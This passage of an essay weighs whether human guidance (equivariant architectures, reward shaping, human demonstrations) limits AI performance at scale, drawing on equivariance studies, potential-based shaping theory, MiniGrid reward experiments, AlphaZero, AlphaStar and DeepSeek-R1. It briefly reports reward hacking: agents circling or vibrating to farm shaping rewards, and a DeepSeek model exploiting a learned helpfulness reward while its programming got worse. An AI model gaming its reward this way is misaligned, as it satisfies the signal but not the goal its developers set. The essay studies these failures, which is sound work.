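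The clearest case of a gap that widens with scale is between two designs for language models, LSTMs and transformers. Many language models before transformers were LSTMs, which read one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much more computation an LSTM needs than a transformer to reach the same prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much at a fairly easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one, while the gap between an older and a newer style of transformer stayed about the same at all scales. The LSTM's fixed memory is a plausible reason, because the network must compress everything it has read into a limited space, and language often refers back a long way. However, the two designs also differ in many other ways.

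### Symmetries that are exactly true

Convolution's built-in assumption is only roughly true of photographs, but physics provides assumptions that are exactly true. We can use these to test the prediction that a network with a correct restriction never does worse than one without it. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. A network $f$ is equivariant if it always behaves this way, so that $f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$ for every rotation $g$ and input $x$. Equivariance is hard guidance because an equivariant network can't represent a function that breaks the symmetry.

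Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested equivariance on simulated objects that fall and collide. From two moments in time, a network had to predict where every corner of every object would be at the next. The researchers trained a standard transformer and an equivariant one of similar structure, with budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, and chose the best model size for each budget. The lowest error each design could reach with a budget of $C$ operations followed these curves:

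$$L_{\text{standard}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

Across the whole range of compute budgets, the equivariant network had about half the error of the standard transformer. The standard transformer's exponent is slightly larger, so the extrapolated curves meet at about $10^{27}$ operations, 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment. But the uncertainty in the two exponents is larger than the difference between them, so the curves may never meet.

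Halving the error is a large advantage. With an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to achieve it. But Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and found that two of their models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time. Their equivariant network ran less efficiently on the hardware, so slow software could cancel most of its advantage.

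They also limited the number of different training examples while holding the computing budget at $10^{18}$ operations. The equivariant network's lead grew as the data became scarcer. It vanished when the standard transformer trained for thousands of passes on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the same scenes, a technique called data augmentation. The person who writes the augmentation code also knows about the symmetry, so augmentation supplies the same human knowledge through the data, as soft guidance.

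Both transformers also had some hard guidance built in. They ignored the order in which they received the objects' surfaces, and they could move each object only as a rigid whole. The rigidity rule substantially improved performance in early trials. The standard transformer was therefore still guided, though less than the other, and the experiment measures the effect of adding one more assumption.

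Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect. Their networks learned to predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom from 34 million examples. All four passed information between atoms, but they handled rotation in different ways. The error fell as a power of the computation used, and the power depended on the design:

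| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent | Error remaining after 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No built-in symmetry | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | Tracks simple directions | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | Tracks more complex geometric quantities | 0.40 | 40% |

The more richly a network represented the symmetry, the faster it improved, so the gap grew with scale. Sutton's argument would imply the opposite. The result is also stronger than in the example with 2 and 10 parameters, where a correct restriction keeps a constant proportional lead. The ordering was the same when the researchers measured computation in hours on identical hardware. The four designs differ in more than their symmetry, but the exponent also improved within eSEN when the researchers let it track more complex quantities.

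Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a soft version, penalising the plain network for wrong answers on five random rotations of a molecule. The network learned slightly more from each example, but each example took six times as much computation, and the exponent for computation didn't change. In this case hard guidance did better than soft. Soft guidance is safer when an assumption might be wrong, but a learner may have to use computation to learn something its designers could have built in.

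The main design they left out is the standard transformer, which was unstable when they tried to scale it up on this task. The network without built-in symmetry in their comparison may therefore be a weak example of a general-purpose design. Their experiments were also small by industry standards, and each model had to fit in the memory of a single graphics processor.

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained standard transformers on molecules from the same large collection, giving them only the atoms' types and coordinates and a few overall properties such as charge. Most physics-based networks consider only atoms within a fixed distance of each other. The transformer learned a similar pattern. Attention in its early layers dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), close to the limits engineers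 usually choose by hand. In later layers, attention reached further when an atom had few neighbours, which a fixed limit doesn't allow. A version with a billion parameters was competitive with a physics-based network on some measures of accuracy, using the same data and the same amount of computation.

This weakens the case that designers have to build in physical knowledge at scale, but it doesn't directly contradict Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, because a plain transformer that is competitive at one training budget might be improving more slowly or more quickly than the physics-based network. To settle the question, researchers would need to train both designs over a wide range of budgets, using the best settings for each.

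*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) explains how to make such comparisons in particle physics. It notes that designs can be compared by operations, hours, energy or the number of different training examples, and that two designs might rank differently on each. It also cites results on jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collision. On datasets of fixed size, equivariant transformers were better at identifying some kinds of jet, where the geometry was relevant. On another task, flavour tagging, there was little or no difference, so a correct assumption can still add almost nothing.

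It isn't settled whether built-in knowledge helps most when data are scarce, as is usually expected. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, reports that the opposite can happen with one method of building in rotational symmetry, which turns each local neighbourhood to a standard orientation. This method can make a network improve faster as data grow, while augmentation can be more accurate when data are scarce.

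### What AlphaFold 3 left out

The best-known decision to remove a built-in symmetry is in AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of biological molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network didn't need to be invariant or equivariant to rotating and shifting the whole molecule, so the developers left this out to simplify the architecture. The tutorial on equivariance quotes this statement in its discussion of the bitter lesson.

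AlphaFold 3 is weak evidence about the value of built-in symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues note that its developers used data augmentation instead, so they still supplied the knowledge in another form. The developers also replaced almost all of the part that produces the final structure, so the system's success can't show how much difference the symmetry alone would have made. The changes to the earlier part of the system were relatively moderate, according to the review article *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology*.

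That earlier part is still quite specialised. It stores information about every pair of units in the molecule, and updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. *SimpleFold* (2025) drops the pairs and the triangle updates, and predicts protein structures with standard transformer blocks. But it starts from the output of a separate language model already trained on protein sequences, which may make up for some of what it leaves out. *SeedFold* (2025) compares several ways to enlarge a folding model, and reports that widening the specialised part that works on pairs is best. If that is right, extra computation helps most in that hand-designed structure, whereas Sutton expected such structure to get in the way.

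AlphaFold 3 is better evidence about how built-in assumptions affect the range of things a system can handle. AlphaFold 2 described a protein by a reference frame for each amino acid (the units that make up proteins) and by the angles of the side chains. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that AlphaFold 3 works on the coordinates of atoms instead, which lets it handle DNA, RNA, ions and small drug-like molecules in a single system. The old description was correct for proteins but had no meaning for molecules without amino acids, so this built-in assumption did make the system narrower. The developers also removed the assumption of rotational symmetry, but that symmetry holds for all these molecules, so keeping it would not have limited the system to proteins.

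## Does a hand-designed reward change what an agent ends up doing?

An extra reward can change which sequences of actions earn the most, and training moves the agent towards those sequences. Every sequence remains possible, whereas a network's architecture limits which functions it can represent. Some extra rewards change which policy is best, while others provably leave the best policy unchanged and only affect how quickly the agent finds it.

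### Why designers add rewards

A reward is sparse if the agent rarely receives it, for example only when it finishes the task. MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds for testing agents, includes a task called DoorKey. The agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, and it receives no reward until it gets there. At first it chooses more or less at random among seven actions at each step. If only one sequence of ten actions solved the task, the agent would find it about once in 282 million attempts. In practice many sequences work, but an agent can still go through its whole training without receiving any reward to learn from.

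Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key as a typical example.

In the best-known failure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while driving it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. According to a passage in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no punishment on the way back.

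Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) retell a similar case in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

### How a small bonus can outweigh the goal

Suppose a goal is three steps away and pays 5 on arrival. To help the agent, a designer adds a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal, while a step away earns nothing. The discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, is 0.99. Going straight to the goal then earns

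$$1+0.99+0.99^2\times(1+5)\approx 7.9$$

Stepping forward and back for ever earns 1 on every second step, which comes to

$$1+0.99^2+0.99^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.99^2}\approx 50$$

The agent now does best by never reaching the goal. The designer could raise the reward for reaching it, but that reward would have to go from 5 to about 49 before going straight there became the best policy. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 would also solve the problem, because going straight then returns 6.8 and going back and forth returns only 5.3. So a bonus that is harmless when an agent mostly counts near rewards can keep it from the goal when it plans far ahead.

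### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which works like height on a map. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. Climbing earns a reward and going back down costs one. Whatever potential the designer chooses, the policies that were optimal before the addition are exactly the ones that are optimal after it.

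The proof comes from adding up the extra rewards along a path $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$, with each one discounted for its delay:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the path never ends and the potentials are bounded, the discount shrinks $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ to zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the agent started, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total and can't change how the policies rank.

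In the example with the goal three steps away, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. The agent starts with a potential of $-3$, so any behaviour should gain exactly 3 after discounting. Going straight to the goal earns 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 for the three steps, which add up to 3 when discounted. Going back and forth endlessly earns 1.02 for each step forward and loses 0.97 for each step back, which also gives a discounted total of 3. Standing still forever earns 0.03 per step, with the same discounted total.

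| Behaviour | Goal's reward only | With 1 added for each step forward | With the potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight to the goal | 4.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Going back and forth for ever | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All three behaviours gain the same 3, so which one is best depends only on the goal's own reward. Klassen points out that the argument also applies to suboptimal policies. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best one with shaping falls short by the same amount without it.

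Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without the potential-based form changes the optimal policy in at least one task. A designer who knows the task well may still be able to add a plain bonus without changing the optimal policy, but has no general guarantee.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem holds only under conditions that are easy to break. The shaping reward must use the same discount as the agent, and in the basic version the potential must depend only on the state. The original proof covers tasks that go on forever and tasks that end in a single final state. Without discounting, the agent must also be certain to reach that final state eventually, and the final state's potential must be zero.

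Many training runs end in other ways, for instance when time runs out. The path then stops at some step $N$, and the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish. This matters because the agent can influence where it ends up. Suppose it is one step from two exits with rewards of 5 and 4, and the designer has given them potentials of 0 and 2 respectively. With a discount of 0.99, the exit with the lower reward now brings $4+0.99\times2=5.98$, compared with 5 for the other, before subtracting the same starting potential from both. Forbes and colleagues describe the remedy, which Marek Grzes published in 2017. The designer treats the potential as zero wherever and whenever the run ends, which removes the leftover term.

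Later researchers have tried to extend the theorem, with mixed success. One extension allows potentials to change over time without affecting the optimal policy. A method from 2015 was meant to convert any ordinary shaping reward into a safe form, but in 2022 one of its inventors and colleagues proved that it protects only the first action of a run. They proposed gradually reducing the weight of the shaping reward to zero during training instead. This restores the original task at the end, but designers have to decide how long the shaping reward should last.

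The same concern applies to exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting places it can't yet predict well. These bonuses don't require a person to work out the steps of a task, but they can still distract the agent from it. Forbes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent got stuck watching a screen of random flashing images because it could never learn to predict the next one. They converted exploration bonuses into a potential-based form and tested them on DoorKey and on Cliff Walking, another simple test task. The conversion kept the agents from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up training.

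### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping has a second description, which shows why experience can overrule it. Many reinforcement learning programs keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program corrects an estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)$$

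Here $a$ is the action, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward at every step, while the other never receives it but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its estimates for each situation $s$.

Given the same experiences, the two learners make identical corrections. At the first step, both corrections contain $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which comes from the extra reward for the shaped learner and from the starting estimates for the other. Both tables then change by the same amount, so the corrections also match at every later step. The tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a situation. Nearly all common methods for choosing actions depend only on the differences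 between the actions' estimates, so the two learners also behave alike.

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an agent three steps away starts with an estimate of $-3$ for each action there. After a step forward, the correction moves that action's estimate towards $0.99\times(-2)=-1.98$, and after a step back, it moves the other estimate towards $0.99\times(-4)=-3.96$. After trying each action once, the agent already rates stepping forward more highly, although it has never seen the goal. If every estimate had started at zero, it would have learned nothing from these steps.

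The potential is therefore soft guidance, because it gives the agent the designer's first guess about how to do the task, and experience gradually replaces that guess. Experience could never correct the reward for collecting rubbish, and a plain bonus for every step forward changes the task itself. However, Wiewiora's exact result is for learners that store their estimates in a table. In a large neural network, changing one estimate affects many others, so an early push in one direction might have longer-lasting effects.

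### The best policy and the policy an agent finds

The 1999 theorem concerns the optimal policy, which an agent with limited training may never find. A potential that rises with distance from the goal would satisfy every condition of the theorem but send the agent the wrong way for a long time. Devidze therefore distinguishes between a reward's invariance, which means that the optimal policies stay the same, and its informativeness, which is how much it speeds up learning.

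A badly chosen potential can make exploration much slower without changing the best policy, because a potential is equivalent to a set of starting estimates. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the starting estimates are too low, the time the agent needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions, but it grows only polynomially if the estimates are too high and the environment has no randomness. Estimates that are too high lead the agent to try new actions, because each one it tries turns out worse than expected.

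The ideal potential is the true value of each situation, meaning the total reward the best policy would earn from there. The agent would then only need to compare the immediate results of its actions. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice people use rough estimates. Klassen explains one that Ng and colleagues tried on a grid where a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate how many steps remained. They also tried a potential half as large. In another version of the task, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it already had.

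Such a potential reduces the search only because the person's estimate is roughly right. The agent spends less time on unpromising squares but can still visit them if the estimate is wrong.

### Rewards written by people and by language models

Wang and colleagues compared rewards from several sources on nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated tasks with robot arms or running bodies. All the agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. On the grid tasks, the main training run lasted 3,000 episodes, or attempts at the task, and the researchers repeated it from ten random starting points.

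Some agents had only the task's own sparse reward. Others had additional rewards that people had designed and tuned by hand. For a third group, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read a description of the task and wrote the reward as a short program. In a further version, the researchers tested the program on 500 episodes, sent the model the results with warnings about likely faults, and asked for a revision, up to three times. The average success rates over the last 100 episodes varied widely between tasks:

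| Task | Sparse reward only | Designed by people | Language model, first attempt | Language model, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

On the larger DoorKey grid, the agent always solved the task with the human-designed reward but almost never with the sparse reward alone. Longer training with the sparse reward, for 4,500 episodes, raised success only to 4.7%. On FourRooms, which has a single goal and no key or door, every added reward made the agent worse on average. On BlockedUnlockPickup, where the agent must move a ball out of the way before using the key, none of the rewards helped much.

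The language model's rewards failed in familiar ways. One program for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, because the many small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. Other programs mixed up the numbers that stand for the different actions. None of the programs had to follow the potential-based form, so even the successful ones had no guarantee of leaving the optimal behaviour unchanged.

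The choice of which program the model wrote affected success far more than chance differences between training runs. The researchers used each of five DoorKey programs to train an agent five times, from different random starting points. They attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of program, although with so few programs the uncertainty range is 66% to 100%.

The gains from revision are harder to interpret. When the model received only the success rate and average reward, its revised programs reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When it received a fixed list of common mistakes, but no diagnosis of its particular program, they reached 87.6% and 70.7%. So much of the improvement came from general advice that people had written. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the same full instructions from the start and compared their first programs with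 their revisions on both tasks. None of the six differences was statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first attempts already reached 99.5% on DoorKey.

The warnings themselves can do damage, as happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper already earns reward continuously for moving forward and staying upright, but its task never counts as solved, so the software recorded a success rate of zero alongside a high reward and warned of reward hacking in every round. In response, the language model removed useful parts of its program. Agents trained this way scored 525, compared with 882 for agents trained with the robot's ordinary reward and the same total number of episodes. Replacing the faulty warning didn't clearly improve the results.

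The strength of a reward matters as well as its form. With an exploration bonus weighted at 0.1, success on a smaller DoorKey grid fell from 99.8% to 13.2%, but at 0.01 the agents solved it every time. All these results come from one learning algorithm, PPO, and a bonus tuned for it may not suit another. This complicates any comparison between more and less guidance, because some of the designer's effort may have gone into compensating for the algorithm.

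### Changing the surroundings instead of the reward

Designers can also leave the reward sparse and make the training environment easier. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on five simulated tasks: hunting deer, finding food while avoiding predators, making a salad, building an axe from parts held by factory workers, and collecting green spheres while avoiding red ones. Each agent had one long run without being returned to a starting position.

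All the agents earned a reward of 100 for completing a task. In one version of reward shaping, agents also earned 1 for picking up something they needed and lost a little at every step, in proportion to their distance from the next subgoal. In another, they earned 1 for picking up an item and lost 100 for dropping it. To shape the environment of the hunting task, the researchers added deer that walked towards the agent. Once the agent had caught these, only the deer that ran away were left. In the factory, workers at first approached the agent with their materials.

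The researchers tested every agent in 100 versions of the original task, without shaped rewards or easier environments, and repeated the training ten times. On every task, agents trained in easier environments did better than those trained with shaped rewards, most clearly in hunting and in the factory. The easier environments gave agents an early chance to earn the real reward and never rewarded them for anything else. In the hunting task, for example, the goal was always to catch a deer, and only the difficulty changed.

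The comparison doesn't show that changing the environment beats every kind of reward shaping, because neither shaped reward was potential-based. For example, dropping an item and picking it up again lowers the agent's total reward by 99, whereas with a potential and no discounting it would leave the total unchanged. An agent could reasonably learn to hold on to an item even when putting it down would help. A fairer comparison would include a potential that measured progress through each task.

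Some help required no plan for the task. In a fixed world with no resets, agents solved none of the salad-making tests, and regular resets raised this only to 12%. When ingredients also appeared at random places during training, agents without resets solved 70%, and agents with resets solved 95%. Too much randomness made the results worse again. In this case, the designers improved the agents' performance on the original, static task by giving them more varied experience.

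### What more training does

The reward of 1 for each step forward in effect narrows the behaviour the agent can reach, even though it rules out no policy. A better algorithm or a longer run brings the agent closer to the policy that earns the most, which is to go back and forth forever. Early in training, the agent might still reach the goal by chance fairly often, so the problem can get worse as the agent improves. The scaling form of the narrowing claim is right in this case, since the extra reward may help a weak learner find its way and then hold back a strong one.

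With a potential-based reward, the designer's guess matters most at the start of training and loses its influence as the agent's estimates approach the true values. The reward only changes how the agent searches, so a poor guess wastes training time but doesn't limit what the agent could eventually learn. The wasted time can still decide the outcome if the training budget is small.

On the larger DoorKey grid, the added reward helped training find a successful policy. The network could represent one all along, but without intermediate rewards the agents hardly ever learned it. Since the network, the algorithm and the number of episodes were the same, this is a direct counterexample to the universal claim that more guidance reduces capability, although only for competence at one task. Wang and colleagues didn't test their agents on anything but the task they had trained on. Co-Reyes and colleagues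 tested theirs on new layouts of the same task, which is a slightly broader test but still leaves open how shaping affects an agent's range of competence.

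## Do human examples set a ceiling on performance?

Showing an agent how people do a task can also help when rewards are rare, because the agent no longer has to find a successful sequence of actions by chance. But an agent that only copies people may end up about as good as they are, which is one of the worries behind Silver and Sutton's call for an era of experience.

### What a perfect imitator does

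Training on examples adjusts a policy $\pi$ to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

averaged over the examples, where $s$ is a situation and $a$ is what the person did in it. The minimum comes when the policy chooses each action exactly as often as people do. Suppose 70% of players find the best move in a certain kind of chess position, while the others make various mistakes. A perfect imitator also finds the best move 70% of the time. Over ten such positions in a row it gets everything right only 2.8% of the time, like the players. Whether a move is good makes no difference to this objective, only whether people play it.

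An imitator can do better than its examples by always playing the move it predicts players are most likely to make. The players make different mistakes, so the best move in each position is the most common one, and the imitator gets all ten positions right. This removes individual errors but not shared ones. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, the imitator makes it every time.

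Search can take a system further. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe how this works in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess without seeing a human game. The network proposes moves and estimates who will win. A search uses those estimates to look ahead, and usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training brings the network's proposals closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero therefore also learns by imitation, but the search it imitates improves as the network does, so copying sets no fixed limit on its performance.

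### Go, chess and StarCraft

AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned Go in this way from random play. In their 2017 paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict the moves of strong human players. The human-trained network was much stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That version had taken months to train.

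Predicting human moves accurately and playing well were therefore different skills. However, the experiment compared self-play alone with imitation alone, so it doesn't show whether human games would have been a bad starting point for self-play. The older AlphaGo started from human games, but it differed from AlphaGo Zero in too many other ways for a comparison of the two to show this.

Research on AlphaZero's chess suggests some of what human games leave out. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero had learned many human chess concepts on its own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For part of its training, its network also came to match the formula that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate threats, but it moved away from that formula as AlphaZero grew stronger. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer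 in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one position, most players would attack the exposed black king with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept its advantage.

Schut and colleagues showed such positions to four top grandmasters, who afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often. Four players is a very small sample, but if players this strong could learn from those positions, a network trained on human games would have seen few examples of the same ideas.

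The opposite happened in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar. The researchers first trained a network to imitate recorded human games, then had many versions of it play each other. During this second stage, a KL penalty kept the program's policy near that of the original imitator, and extra rewards encouraged it to follow building plans that people had used. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the human data.

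The difference is probably due to how hard each game is to explore. Random moves in Go soon produce a finished game with a winner. A StarCraft strategy may need thousands of coordinated actions before it gives the player an advantage, and the player can't see most of what the opponent is doing. Even with all this human guidance, AlphaStar became better than nearly all human players, so the examples helped it find good strategies without capping its skill.

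### DeepSeek's experiment with less human guidance

DeepSeek made the best-known attempt to remove human examples from the post-training of a language model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that when models learn to reason from human examples, their performance is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". They hypothesised that human reasoning patterns might limit what a model explores. One reason, according to an extended version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is that written solutions often omit the steps where people checked their work or changed their minds.

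To test this, they trained R1-Zero from a base model using only reinforcement learning, skipping the usual fine-tuning on examples. The training problems covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began, but did not judge the reasoning itself.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm gave answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage of

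$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. The model can learn from a question only if it already solves it now and then.

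On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

DeepSeek then built a more heavily guided model, R1, in four stages. Engineers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, which produced a version called Dev1. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems turned this into Dev2. For Dev3, they fine-tuned the base model again, on about 600,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems, which they had filtered for correctness, and 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers,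 produced R1. Guo and colleagues report these scores, in per cent:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
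| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev1 did much worse than R1-Zero at mathematics, and Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. The final model caught up with R1-Zero on AIME but stayed 9 points behind on CNMO, a Chinese olympiad, and 4 points behind on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These lasting gaps are better evidence for the hypothesis than Dev1's temporary drop.

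Outside reasoning, R1-Zero, the less guided model, was much weaker than R1. On AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%. R1-Zero also followed instructions less well than its base model, which scored 58.6% on IF-Eval. Reinforcement learning with hardly any human judgement had narrowed the range of tasks the model did well, and human examples and preference training widened it again. The examples could also help with practical programming. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, the score rose from 25.6% at Dev2 to 44.8% at Dev3, after DeepSeek added software engineering examples.

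### Why the stages are not a clean test

Dev1 seems to be the base model after fine-tuning on the human-style examples alone, before any reinforcement learning. The base model scored about 16% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, so a few thousand examples appear to have raised its score by more than 40 points. Dev1 scores 19 points lower than R1-Zero in the table, but this doesn't show that the examples lowered R1-Zero's score, because Dev1 didn't start from R1-Zero.

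The reasoning in the examples came mostly from a model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero wrote the original solutions, and the engineers kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. Human guidance here affected the style of the reasoning much more than the problem-solving method.

The reinforcement learning differed as well. R1-Zero's training used about 101,000 GPU hours, compared with 41,000 for R1. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers to 65,536 tokens, and the model's performance jumped at that point. R1's first round of reinforcement learning kept the limit at 32,768. Any of these differences could account for the gap on CNMO. A clean test would take two copies of the base model, train only one on the human-style examples, and then give both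 identical reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also rewarded R1, but not R1-Zero, for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. It tested this reward separately on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same, and programming scores fell slightly. This is the paper's most direct measurement of how much a human preference about reasoning lowered performance, and the drop was small, at least for that model.

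Other kinds of guidance caused more trouble. When DeepSeek trained a model for too long with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming, a case of reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 training steps. It also tried process supervision but gave it up because reasoning steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model could easily exploit a learned judge of them.

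Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a base model trained on human examples. The base model's 14.8 trillion training tokens included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. When DeepSeek tried the same kind of training earlier on smaller base models, their AIME results did not meaningfully improve. Human writing seems to have supplied the solutions that the rewards then selected, so the model still depended heavily on human examples even after they were removed from post-training.

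### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

If the base model can already produce the solutions, reinforcement learning may only make it produce them more often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Take a test with two problems. The base model solves an easy one 20% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one never. Their average scores are:

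| Attempts per problem ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does four times as well as the base model. With 100 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one of them:

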